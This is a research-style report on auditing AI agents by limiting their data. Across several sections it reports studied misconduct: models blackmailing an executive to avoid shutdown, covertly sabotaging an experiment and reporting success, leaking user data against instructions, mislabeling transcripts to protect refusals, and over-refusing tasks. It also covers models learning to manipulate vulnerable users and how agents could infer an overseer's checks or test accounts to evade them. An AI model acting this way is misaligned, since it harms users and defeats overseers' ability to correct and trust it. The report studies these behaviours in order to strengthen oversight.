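### What inspectable memory gives back

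A complete and readable memory page would restore some of the overseer's ability to check the assistant. If she sees the note "trusts this supplier", she knows that the assistant's agreement about that supplier is weaker evidence, and she can correct or delete the note. She can still give full weight to its answers on matters where it has no record of her opinion, though the memory profiles in the study by Jain and colleagues increased agreement even on disputes that didn't involve the students.

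Reading a memory page is also safer than asking the assistant what it knows. If she asks whether it has learned that she will check invoice 143, she reveals her plan. She can search the page for the number without telling the assistant anything, as long as the product doesn't record her search where the assistant can read it.

But if the number isn't there, she can't conclude that the assistant doesn't know it. ChatGPT's new summary, which came out just as the audit was starting, may not solve this problem. A reply in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, paraphrases the FAQ as saying that the summary is a high-level synthesis and need not include every memory. The assistant could therefore remember a number that the summary leaves out.

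She can test the effect of memory by asking the same question in an ordinary chat and a temporary one, with the same documents and neutral wording. If only the ordinary chat sides with her, memory may be responsible. She should repeat the comparison several times, because answers vary even when memory plays no part. In PersistBench, GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the sycophancy samples with one attempt and 59% with three.

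Switching memory off during an audit may not stop the assistant from remembering it later. According to OpenAI's FAQ, switching memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user switches it back on. An overseer who discusses her findings with memory off and turns it on again the next day could therefore expose the whole discussion to the assistant. Holding the discussion in a temporary chat avoids this.

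ChatGPT now updates its memories automatically, so a note that shaped an answer in March may be gone by the time the user questions that answer in May. She could then check the note only if she had saved a dated copy of the memory page.

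## Agents that hold private information about their overseers

An agent that can read its overseer's messages may learn her secrets as well as her opinions. If one of those secrets could damage her, the agent could get around her checks by threatening to reveal it, even without knowing what she will check. She can still find its errors, but she may be afraid to act on them. Suppose she has a 66% chance of finding at least one false report among the 200 invoices, and a threat would silence her half the time. The chance that she finds a false report and acts on it is then 33%, even though the agent doesn't know which 20 invoices she will check.

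### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic tested whether agents would make such threats in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study it published in June 2025. The best-known scene is described by Palat, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*:

1. The agent works for a fictional company called Summit Bridge and has access to its email. Its instructions tell it to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions.
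2. Some of the emails indicate that the company will shut the agent down.
3. Others suggest that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible for that decision, is having an extramarital affair.
4. The agent then chooses what to do, and the researchers record whether it threatens to expose him.

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives a rate of about 84% for an earlier version of the scene, in which the affair involved an engineer. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that Anthropic later tested 16 models and found the problem in other developers' models too. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) quotes the study as finding that models from every developer at least sometimes turned to blackmail, leaks or similar acts when they had no other way to avoid replacement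 or achieve their goals.

Anthropic varied both the threat to the agent and the conflict with its assigned goal. It found that Claude can attempt blackmail in a scenario that contains both, as quoted in NDTV's *This AI Model "Was Ready To Kill Someone"* (2026). *AM-Bench* (2026), a later suite of 35 scenarios, ran a similar comparison on ten leading models. Misbehavior rose most reliably with threat and opportunity, and was close to zero without them.

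### Which facts the agent needed

The agent learned from the company's email that a shutdown was planned, that Johnson's role made Johnson the person to pressure to prevent it, and that Johnson was having an affair, which the agent could use as leverage. It did not need to know anything about Johnson's private life to handle the company's correspondence.

No condition in Anthropic's study removed mailbox access alone, so the study did not isolate the effect of data minimization. Even that condition would have been hard to interpret, because an agent without the mailbox would not have learned of the shutdown or the affair and could not have sent a threat. A better test would delete only the emails about the affair and keep the mailbox and the shutdown notice. The agent could not then threaten to reveal the affair, but it might look for another way to stop the shutdown. *AM-Bench* doesn't isolate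 this effect either, since an opportunity to misbehave need not involve private data.

*GapLeak* (2026) gives web agents the same task under five conditions, ranging from free access to all the ordinary task materials to explicit limits on which sources they may open. It measures privacy risks, not whether agents use what they find against anyone, but researchers could adapt its design to test that.

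Some indirect evidence suggests that the secret mattered more than the agent's stated wish to survive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) reran the blackmail scene on four models that write out their reasoning before they act. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. If the removed idea came back, they removed it again until it no longer did.

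They sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown, and measured how far removing an idea changed them:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

P(a) is the probability of outcome a without the idea, and Q(a) is its probability with the original sentence in place. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one declaring that the model's survival came before other ethical considerations, scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two possible outcomes, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% would score about 0.002. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision to blackmail seems to come from recognizing leverage and planning to use it.

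However, they deleted sentences from the model's reasoning rather than emails from its mailbox. A motive can also affect a model without appearing in its reasoning. In another of their experiments, a hint about a multiple-choice answer gradually biased a model's reasoning even when the model never mentioned the hint.

### Was the scene too contrived?

The scene puts a threat to the agent, the person responsible for it and that person's secret in one mailbox, which would rarely happen by chance. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suggest that Claude treated the scene as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. In a related sabotage scene, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the experiment is a poor guide to how often blackmail would occur in ordinary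 work. But an executive who received the blackmail email would face the same threat whatever led the model to write it.

The agent had few ways to prevent the shutdown, but it could also have accepted it. After further training, a Claude model considered five options, including blackmail and telling the company's leaders about the affair, and chose to comply. It noted that the leaders had approved the shutdown through a legitimate process.

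*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident that resembles part of the scene. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, an open-source software project. When a human maintainer reviewed and rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. Restricting mailbox access would not prevent an attack based on material that anyone can find online.

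### What newer models do

The 96% blackmail rate no longer applies to Claude. skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why* quotes Anthropic's statement that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has engaged in blackmail in this evaluation. Anthropic achieved this by changing how its models behave rather than by withholding information about the affair from them.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in scenes much like those in the tests. This reduced its average rate of misbehavior across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well although it was nothing like the tests.

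Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenes resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on, so the test made it look safer than it was. Opus 4.5 scored 0% without this training, though Kutasov and colleagues caution that the result covers only their current tests. A model may also recognize the blackmail scene if its training data described it.

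These results don't carry over to other companies' models. In *AM-Bench*, misbehavior was common, but no two of the ten models had the same pattern of weaknesses.

Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one scenario, Gemini worked on a fictional AI research project and had objected to an experiment. It read the team's messages, which showed that the decision was final. It reasoned that canceling the run would alert the project lead, who would probably restart it. So it replaced a key file with zeros, which let the run finish normally without doing what the team intended, and reported success.

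Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did, although most sometimes intervened openly. The researchers had looked for scenes that caused failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. In the run described here, the project lead uncovered the sabotage by asking whether the approved files had been used. The agent admitted that they hadn't, but an overseer can't count on an honest answer.

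Private information can also help the wrong person. In another scene, Gemini found a confidential personnel file and used it to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. In a third, GPT-5.5 found that its user was committing fraud. In one run it leaked facts from the user's laptop to a lawyer and, after the user had told it to stop, warned his investors. Keeping those files from the agent would have protected a dishonest user, but Lynch and colleagues point out that an agent may be wrong about someone's guilt. They think the agent should refuse to help instead of acting on its own.

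### Withholding what the overseer will do next

In one of the 2026 experiments, Lynch and colleagues removed a single piece of information about an overseer's plans. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The standard prompt also included a statement that the developer would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse in this way.

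The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview, with 90 attempts per version.

| Version of the prompt | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Standard: "non-compliant" discourages the behavior | 85.6% |
| Sentence about the consequence removed | 27.8% |
| Consequence reversed: "compliant" discourages the behavior | 16.7% |
| Standard, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% |
| Standard, with an option to decline | 4.4% |

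Removing one sentence from the judge's prompt cut the number of wrong labels by about two-thirds. The judge did not need that sentence to apply the definition, so the overseer lost nothing by withholding it. But the prompt still revealed that the labels were for a training process, and some of the remaining errors came from a loose definition of compliance.

Clearer instructions reduced the error rate further without hiding anything, but they didn't necessarily produce more correct labels. With the stricter definition, the model gave no usable label in 75.6% of attempts, and when given the option to decline, it mostly did. Unlike a wrong label, a missing one at least alerts the overseer, who can then read the transcript herself.

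The effect was much weaker in models from other companies, which gave 1% to 14% wrong labels in the standard version. The comparison is unfair to Claude because every transcript showed a Claude model refusing over issues that Claude models tend to care about.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A model can also use information about people without anyone having a secret. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to earn approval from simulated users. They started with Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training, and repeated these steps:

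1. The model talks with many simulated users.
2. A second model plays each user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones.
4. They train the model on both, then start again with the updated model.

In the therapy conversations, users described problems such as gambling or violent impulses. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with a memory section that described the user and suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

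Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language were no different from the original model's. With so few users affected, the problem barely showed in population averages.

An overseer who reads random conversations also has a fair chance of missing it. If 2% of users receive harmful advice and she reads one conversation from each of n users, the chance that she sees at least one harmful case is

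1 − 0.98ⁿ.

An overseer who reads 20 conversations has a 33% chance of seeing a harmful one, and she needs to read 149 to reach 95%. If she tests the model only through her own account, or reads only conversations with confident, independent users, her chance is zero however many she reads. She also has to recognize the harm when she sees it. In a separate booking task, the model learned to lie that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful examples during training, it stopped lying and instead nudged users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

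### Removing the memory section

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the model could find gameable users with less information. In these tests, half the users were gameable.

| What distinguished the users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Obvious clues in the first message, no memory section | Targeted them faster than with the memory section |
| Subtle clues in the first message, no memory section | Struggled after one turn, succeeded with two |
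| Nothing at first, only later replies | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
| A favorite color in the memory section | Targeted them faster than with descriptions of gullibility |

Deleting the memory section therefore did little good when the user's own words gave the same information. The favorite-color test also suggests that removing only facts that look sensitive may not be enough. If users who like red happen to reward bad advice, the model can identify them by that preference alone.

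But withholding information can help the overseer even when it doesn't stop the harm. In the test where only later replies revealed which users were gameable, the model often misjudged users and gave harmful advice to 20% of those who weren't. An overseer who read 20 conversations with users who weren't gameable would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. With better clues, the model could have limited its harmful advice to gameable users.

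Withholding clues could help more when gameable users are rare. Suppose the model can't tell users apart, and harmful advice raises its rating by g with a gameable user but lowers it by l with anyone else. With an even split, harmful advice pays on average whenever g is greater than l. If only 2% are gameable, it pays only if

0.02g > 0.98l,

so g has to be more than 49 times l. Williams and colleagues expected the share of gameable users to matter in this way, but they tested the reduced-information versions only with an even split.

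The users in these experiments were themselves language models, and some of the tasks were unrealistic. Williams and colleagues reply that the danger doesn't depend on most people behaving like the simulated users, since the model learned to exploit a 2% minority. They repeated their main training experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and again found a large rise in harmful behavior. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. All of this work dates from 2024, so it shows how targeting can arise but not how often it occurs in current models.

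Paid evaluators are harder to target than users because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share. An overseer can get the same protection by checking the agent through accounts that it can't connect to her. Some of these accounts should have histories and writing styles like those of the users most likely to accept bad advice, since an agent that adjusts its behavior to the person will behave well towards an account that looks like an auditor's.

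## How much data can be withheld before the work suffers

An overseer gains little by withholding data from an agent if the agent can then no longer do its job. When Pulipaka and colleagues applied the strictest memory filter they tried, models failed nearly every task that memory should have helped with. The loss in performance depends on how much of the data a task needs, which researchers have measured for single prompts and for agents.

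### The smallest prompt that still works

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, looked for the most private version of a prompt that still gets a good answer. Their software marks the personal details in a prompt, such as names, places and dates. It can then retain a detail, abstract it (by changing "New York" to "a city in the U.S.") or redact it, leaving only a label for the type of detail. They write the problem as

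maximize Priv(τ(x, a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x, a)))) ≥ γ.

Here x is the prompt, a is the list of choices, one for each detail, and τ(x, a) is the rewritten prompt. F is the model that answers it. R replaces each label in the answer with the original detail, so a letter to a redacted name is addressed correctly. Priv measures privacy, Util measures the quality of the answer, and γ is the lowest quality the user will accept.

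In the experiments, each answer passed or failed. For open-ended prompts, GPT-4o judged whether the answer covered everything the user had asked for, using the model's answer to the full prompt as the standard. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the right option five times out of five.

A prompt with ten details has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible versions, too many to test one by one. The algorithm, called freeze-then-search, shortens the work:

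1. The software redacts one detail and leaves the rest in place, then does the same with abstraction. If the answer fails both times, it freezes that detail, which stays in the prompt. It repeats this for every detail.
2. It redacts all the other details at once, or abstracts those whose redaction failed in step 1, and tests the result.
3. If the answer fails, it creates new versions, each of which reveals one detail by one step more.
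4. It tests the most private version it has not yet tried, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until an answer passes.

A small language model decides which of two versions is more private. It matched human raters on 71% of pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least 80% of the raters agreed with each other.

In an invented example, a user writes, "I'm Priya Nair. I land in Porto on 23 June and visit a warehouse by the Clérigos Tower the next day. Will the shops be open?" A good answer has to mention that 24 June is a local holiday in Porto. Step 1 might go as follows.

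| Detail | Redacted alone | Abstracted alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya Nair | Pass | Pass | Goes into the search |
| Porto | Pass, because the tower identifies the city | Pass | Goes into the search |
| Clérigos Tower | Pass, because the prompt names Porto | Pass | Goes into the search |
| 23 June | Fail | Fail | Frozen |

In step 2, the software redacts the name, the city and the tower together. The answer fails because the prompt no longer identifies the city Priya means. Replacing the city with "a city in Portugal" also fails because the holiday is only local. After more failures, the search reaches a version that names either Porto or the tower. If the comparison model rates the city as less revealing than the tower, the final prompt keeps Porto and 23 June and hides the rest.

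The search can't protect the prompts it's run on, because the software has to send the model the full version of each one to get an answer for comparison. But an overseer could run it on last year's invoices, note which fields the work required, and withhold the others from then on.

### What nine models could do without

Zhou and colleagues ran the search for nine models. They used 315 open-ended prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations, and 218 multiple-choice questions from the medical test MedQA and the legal test CaseHOLD. The table gives the share of details in each category.

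| Model | Open-ended: redacted | Open-ended: abstracted | Open-ended: retained | Multiple-choice: redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
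| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 could do without most of the details, while the smallest model could do without only a few. The trend between them is uneven, since EXAONE needed more details than a Qwen model less than a quarter of its size. The smallest model may also seem to need more data than it does because its answers are unstable. If its answer changes with the wording, it can fail the comparison even when the missing detail was irrelevant. Still, the results suggest that an overseer can withhold more from a capable agent than from a weak one, although a capable agent may also infer more of what she withheld.

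Places and times were harder to remove than names and organizations. In the ShareGPT prompts, the search redacted 94% of names and 96% of organizations for GPT-5, but only 69% of places and 78% of dates and times. A name is often incidental to a request, and the software can restore it afterwards, whereas a request for directions or a schedule is about the place or the time.

The multiple-choice results probably overstate how much data a model can do without. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that all nine models, including the smallest, had answered correctly in every one of five runs, so the questions were easy for the strongest models. GPT-5 also kept choosing the right answers to the medical questions after the software had redacted 709 of 743 details about patients' health, which a doctor would struggle to do. The model may have worked from the answer options, or it may have recognized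 exam questions from its training data, a problem Zhou and colleagues warn about. If it recognized the questions, the result is little evidence of how well it would do with a new patient.

The open-ended prompts are a better guide, but each of their results depends on a single judgment by GPT-4o, which could miss a subtle loss of quality. The prompts are also single messages, and in a long task, a detail that doesn't affect the first answer may matter twenty steps later.

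### Models overestimate what they need

Asking a model which details it needs would be much quicker. Zhou and colleagues gave each model the prompt with its list of details and asked it to choose the most private options that would keep the answer just as good. The table compares these choices with the search results.

| Model | Legal: redacted by search | Legal: redacted by the model's choice | Medical: redacted by search | Medical: redacted by the model's choice |
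|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 87% | 96% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | >99% | 0% | 97% | <1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 96% | 78% | 89% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 7% | 96% | 1% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 73% | 70% | 76% | 55% |

Most models shared more than they needed to, usually by abstracting details they could have redacted, even though they had been told that redaction protects privacy better. GPT-4.1 could answer the legal questions without 401 of the 402 details, but it abstracted 95% of them and redacted none. Claude Sonnet 4 left 48% unchanged. GPT-5 did well on the legal questions but redacted only 12% of the details in the WildChat prompts.

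In some cases, a model chose to withhold more data than the search did, and the answer still passed. The search therefore doesn't always find the minimum, and the models may need even less data than the first table suggests.

An agent's request for access is weak evidence that it needs the access. If an agent that processes invoices asks for access to its overseer's inbox, she can run it on last month's invoices with and without the inbox and compare the results.

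### What agents lose without memory

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measures how much less useful an agent becomes when its memory is limited. The agents worked in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, over groups of four to six sessions. In one session, a user might agree on a refund amount but tell the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, the agent had to pay the right amount, though that session's materials didn't include it. In the hardest tasks, the user had changed the amount in between.

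The table gives results for GPT-4.1 mini. It shows success as a range across the three kinds of work on the hardest tasks, but the costs come from easier customer-support tasks.

| Memory | What the agent receives | Success with changed facts | Cost per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing from earlier sessions | 0% | $0.46 |
| Fact store | A list in which new facts overwrite old ones | 75–100% | $0.66 |
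| Retrieval | Earlier passages that resemble the current task | 35–70% | $0.73 |
| Summary | A summary that a model rewrites after each session | 70–100% | $0.95 |
| Hybrid | The fact store and retrieval together | 50–80% | $1.11 |
| Full replay | Transcripts of all earlier sessions | 95–100% | $1.26 |

The zero in the first row is a result of the design, since Mishra and Mishra made sure that an agent could not find the fact anywhere but in memory. On tasks that didn't depend on earlier sessions, the agent without memory succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. The cost of switching memory off therefore depends on the mix of work. If a share d of an agent's tasks depend on earlier sessions, and it would get a share s of those right with memory, it loses about

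d × s

of its overall success rate. With d = 10% and s = 90%, the loss is 9 percentage points. In the benchmark, d was 50% by design, so the results don't show how large it is in ordinary work.

An agent can also do better with less memory. Retrieval gives it both the old refund amount and the new one without showing which is current, while a fact store contains only the new one. Adding retrieval to the fact store made the results worse because it brought back the old amounts. Even when retrieval supplied the correct current values, the agent acted on them in only 30 of 55 cases.

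An overseer could therefore limit an agent to current facts with little harm to its work, and in some cases the work would improve. She should still keep the old values in her own records.

The advantage of overwriting old facts also appeared with newer models. In customer support, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 75% of the hardest tasks with retrieval and on all of them with a summary or a fact store. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 75% even with full transcripts. When it failed, it quoted the correct refund but declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". The benchmark counts this as a failure, but an overseer might prefer an agent that asks for approval first.

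These are small tests on invented tasks, with ten groups of sessions for each combination of work, difficulty and memory. A poor result with limited memory may reflect badly made memory software rather than a lack of data. When Mishra and Mishra replaced a hand-written program for extracting facts with a language model, success on one set of IT tasks fell from 100% to 40%.

### Agents that look for missing data

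An agent may do extra work to replace information it has lost, so its success rate can understate the effect of withholding data. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026), agents had up to 24 turns to complete a planning task. When software cut their working context to a fifth of its size by dropping older material, GPT-5.5 completed 85% of tasks, compared with 80% without the cut, a difference that chance could explain. But the number of times it looked up information roughly tripled, from 21 to 64.

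Restoring the dropped facts removed about half of the extra lookups. A summary of the same length that kept the facts avoided most of them. In a second environment, where the agent could observe what it needed directly, Liu found no increase in lookups. An overseer who restricts an agent should therefore read its log of lookups as well as its success rate. If the agent repeatedly searches for the same delivery note, she can tell that the task needs it.

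An agent's searches can also lead it to sources that were meant to be off limits. *GapLeak* reports that instructing web agents to use only the necessary sources reduced disclosure only partly, because the agents could still reach the sensitive ones, and that it also lowered task success.

In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) measured more closely how much such instructions impair agents' work. They gave agents built on six models 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. For each task, the agent received a conversation or document containing the information it needed and some private facts it didn't. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code after reading a chat that also mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence.

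This benchmark measures utility by whether the website ends up in the right state, for example with a new post under the right title. GPT-4o separately checked the agent's actions for the private facts. After Zharmagambetov and colleagues added instructions and worked examples on using only necessary data, the GPT-4o agent's share of tasks without a leak rose from 64% to 92%, and its success rate fell from 46% to 42%. The other agents' success rates fell by 2 to 6 percentage points.

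Most of the lost tasks were refusals, such as an agent declining to comment on a post. The agents still had all the data, so the loss came from excessive caution. Removing the irrelevant facts beforehand might avoid these refusals and even improve performance, since one agent confused a person's current GitLab account with one from a previous job. But when the researchers had GPT-4o filter the data first, the results were unsatisfactory, which fits with how poorly models judge what a task needs.

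All six models date from 2024, and each completed fewer than half of the tasks. Current agents would probably complete more, but the experiment can't show whether instructions would hurt their performance less.

### When the withheld data is the work

In AgentDAM, the private facts were irrelevant by design, so a perfect filter could have withheld them all without hurting the task. But much of an assistant's work involves facts that are needed for some tasks and not others. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and paired them with tasks so that the same attribute could be essential for one and inappropriate for another. For example, a medical condition belongs in a letter to an insurer but not in one to a landlord, so no fixed list of forbidden facts can handle both. *CIMemories* reports that leading models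 revealed up to 69% of attributes where they shouldn't have.

Some work, such as managing a calendar, consists of using personal data. Suppose an overseer has meetings in 24 of her 40 working hours each week. An agent that can't see her calendar, picking hours at random, will find a free one 40% of the time, so withholding the whole calendar ruins the work. But the agent seldom needs every field in the calendar.

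| Task | What the agent needs | What the overseer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Find a free hour | Free and busy times | Titles, places and guests |
| Leave time to travel between meetings | Times and places | Titles and guests |
| Cancel the least important meeting | Times, titles and guests | Perhaps the places |

In the first task, an entry called "check invoice 143 with supplier" can appear to the agent as "busy". Zhou and colleagues call this abstraction, and it keeps the check secret without harming the work. In the last task, the agent has to judge the title, so hiding it would probably lead to the wrong cancellation. The overseer could handle that request herself, or keep her audit appointments in a calendar that the agent can't open and block out the time in the calendar it uses.

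*CI-Work*, a benchmark of agents in simulated companies, found that higher task utility often went with more privacy violations. A company that chooses an agent by its success rate alone could therefore end up with one that uses the data it can read more freely. But this correlation doesn't show that limiting an agent's data would make it less useful.

### How to test auditing power directly

These studies measure privacy and task performance, but none tests whether an overseer catches more errors or false reports when an agent has less data. Measuring privacy is a poor substitute for that test because the facts that weaken an audit may not be personal. For example, a filter that removes every name and address would leave the number 143 in place.

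A direct test could simulate the month of 200 invoices many times. The experimenters would know the correct result for every invoice, the agent would have something to gain from false reports, and the overseer would check 20 invoices each month. The test should separately vary the data the agent needs for the work, such as delivery notes, and the data it could use to learn about the overseer, such as her past corrections, her calendar or the list of invoices she has picked to check.

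An experiment that withheld both the overseer's picks and the delivery notes at once could give misleading results. Suppose an agent with full access files 6 wrong reports a month and keeps them away from 10 of the overseer's 20 picks. If she then withholds both, the agent might file 10 wrong reports, scattered at random.

| What the overseer withholds | Wrong reports | Average share she catches | Wrong reports she misses |
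|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5% | 5.7 |
| Her picks only | 6 | 10% | 5.4 |
| Her picks and the delivery notes | 10 | 10% | 9.0 |

Withholding both doubles the share of wrong reports the overseer catches, but the number she misses also rises, so the test should count missed errors too.

The experiment should include human overseers who choose their own checks, because an agent can't use past corrections to predict checks chosen at random. It would need about 73 simulated months under each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 66% from one of 43% at the usual 5% significance level.

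## What a model can infer from the data it is still given

Withholding a fact from an agent helps the overseer only if the agent can't work it out from the data it still has. Many facts leave traces in emails, order histories or things people wrote years ago, and language models have become good at inferring those facts from them.

### Personal details in ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave the first large demonstration that language models can infer personal details from ordinary text, often when the writer never stated them. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, which is known for this unusual traffic maneuver.

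The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labeling them for eight attributes, including age, income and location. The labelers could see which forum each comment came from and search the internet for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments. Even so, GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to 66% with 70 billion.

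Because the labels were themselves inferences, these figures measure agreement with a careful human reader. Staab and colleagues also chose forums where people tend to reveal such details. For an overseer, the more important result may be their estimate that the models did the work at a hundredth of the human cost. Few people would pay an investigator to study an overseer's mailbox for hints about her plans, but an agent that reads the mailbox anyway can do so for almost nothing. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agents compiled an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user.

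An agent can also learn personal details by asking questions. Staab and colleagues had a GPT-4 chatbot make friendly conversation while secretly trying to find out a user's age, sex and place of residence. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time. Real people may be more or less careful than the simulated users, but an overseer could also accidentally reveal something when her agent asks how her week looks.

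### Linking text to a person

An overseer may test an agent through an account under another name, so that the agent treats her as an ordinary user. This works only if the agent can't recognize her from what she writes. Three studies from 2026 measured how well models can re-identify people, which means linking anonymous text to a named person.

All three used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI, and Anthropic removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists who mentioned published work and used a model with web search to match 6 of them to particular publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. A paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee was, but some of the matches were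 theses, which have a single author. Li rejected a seventh match that the model had rated just as highly, because the project in the interview was probably still under review. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the people in 33 of the scientists' interviews. Their agent named 11, apparently 9 correctly. They had no list of true names to check against, so they also built tests with known answers. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and had a model remove the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for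 25.

The task in a larger test was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Language models summarized what each account revealed, software shortlisted similar accounts, and more capable models compared the candidates and decided whether to name one. The table shows the share of people that each method identified when 90% or 99% of the names it gave had to be right.

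| Method | Identified with 90% of names right | Identified with 99% of names right |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity of summaries only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Model comparison, little reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Model comparison, more reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

More reasoning helped only at the stricter level, where the model had to reject almost every false match. These rates are probably higher than they would be for people who try to hide, since everyone in the sample had openly linked the two accounts.

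Two further tests come closer to the overseer's situation. Lermen and colleagues split the Reddit comments of 5,000 people into two sets, at least a year apart, and looked for each person's later comments among 10,000 candidates. They matched a third of the people, with 99% of the matches correct. Using only comments about films, they identified 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An overseer's test account is therefore harder to link to her if she writes little in it and avoids her usual subjects, or if somebody else writes the messages.

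Only a few of an agent's users will be overseers in disguise, which makes false alarms more of a problem for the agent. Lermen and colleagues give the share of matches that are correct as

πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match. Of those accounts, the method matches a share T correctly and a share M to the wrong person. It also wrongly matches a share F of the accounts that have no true match. Suppose an overseer runs 2% of the accounts an agent serves, and the agent compares each account only with her writing, so M is zero. If T is 50% and F is 1%, only about half of the accounts the agent flags are hers.

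That would be a poor result for someone who wants to expose a person, but it could be enough to defeat the overseer's tests, because evading a check can require much less certainty than identifying the person behind it. The agent would have to behave well towards only about 2% of accounts, which would include half of the overseer's test accounts.

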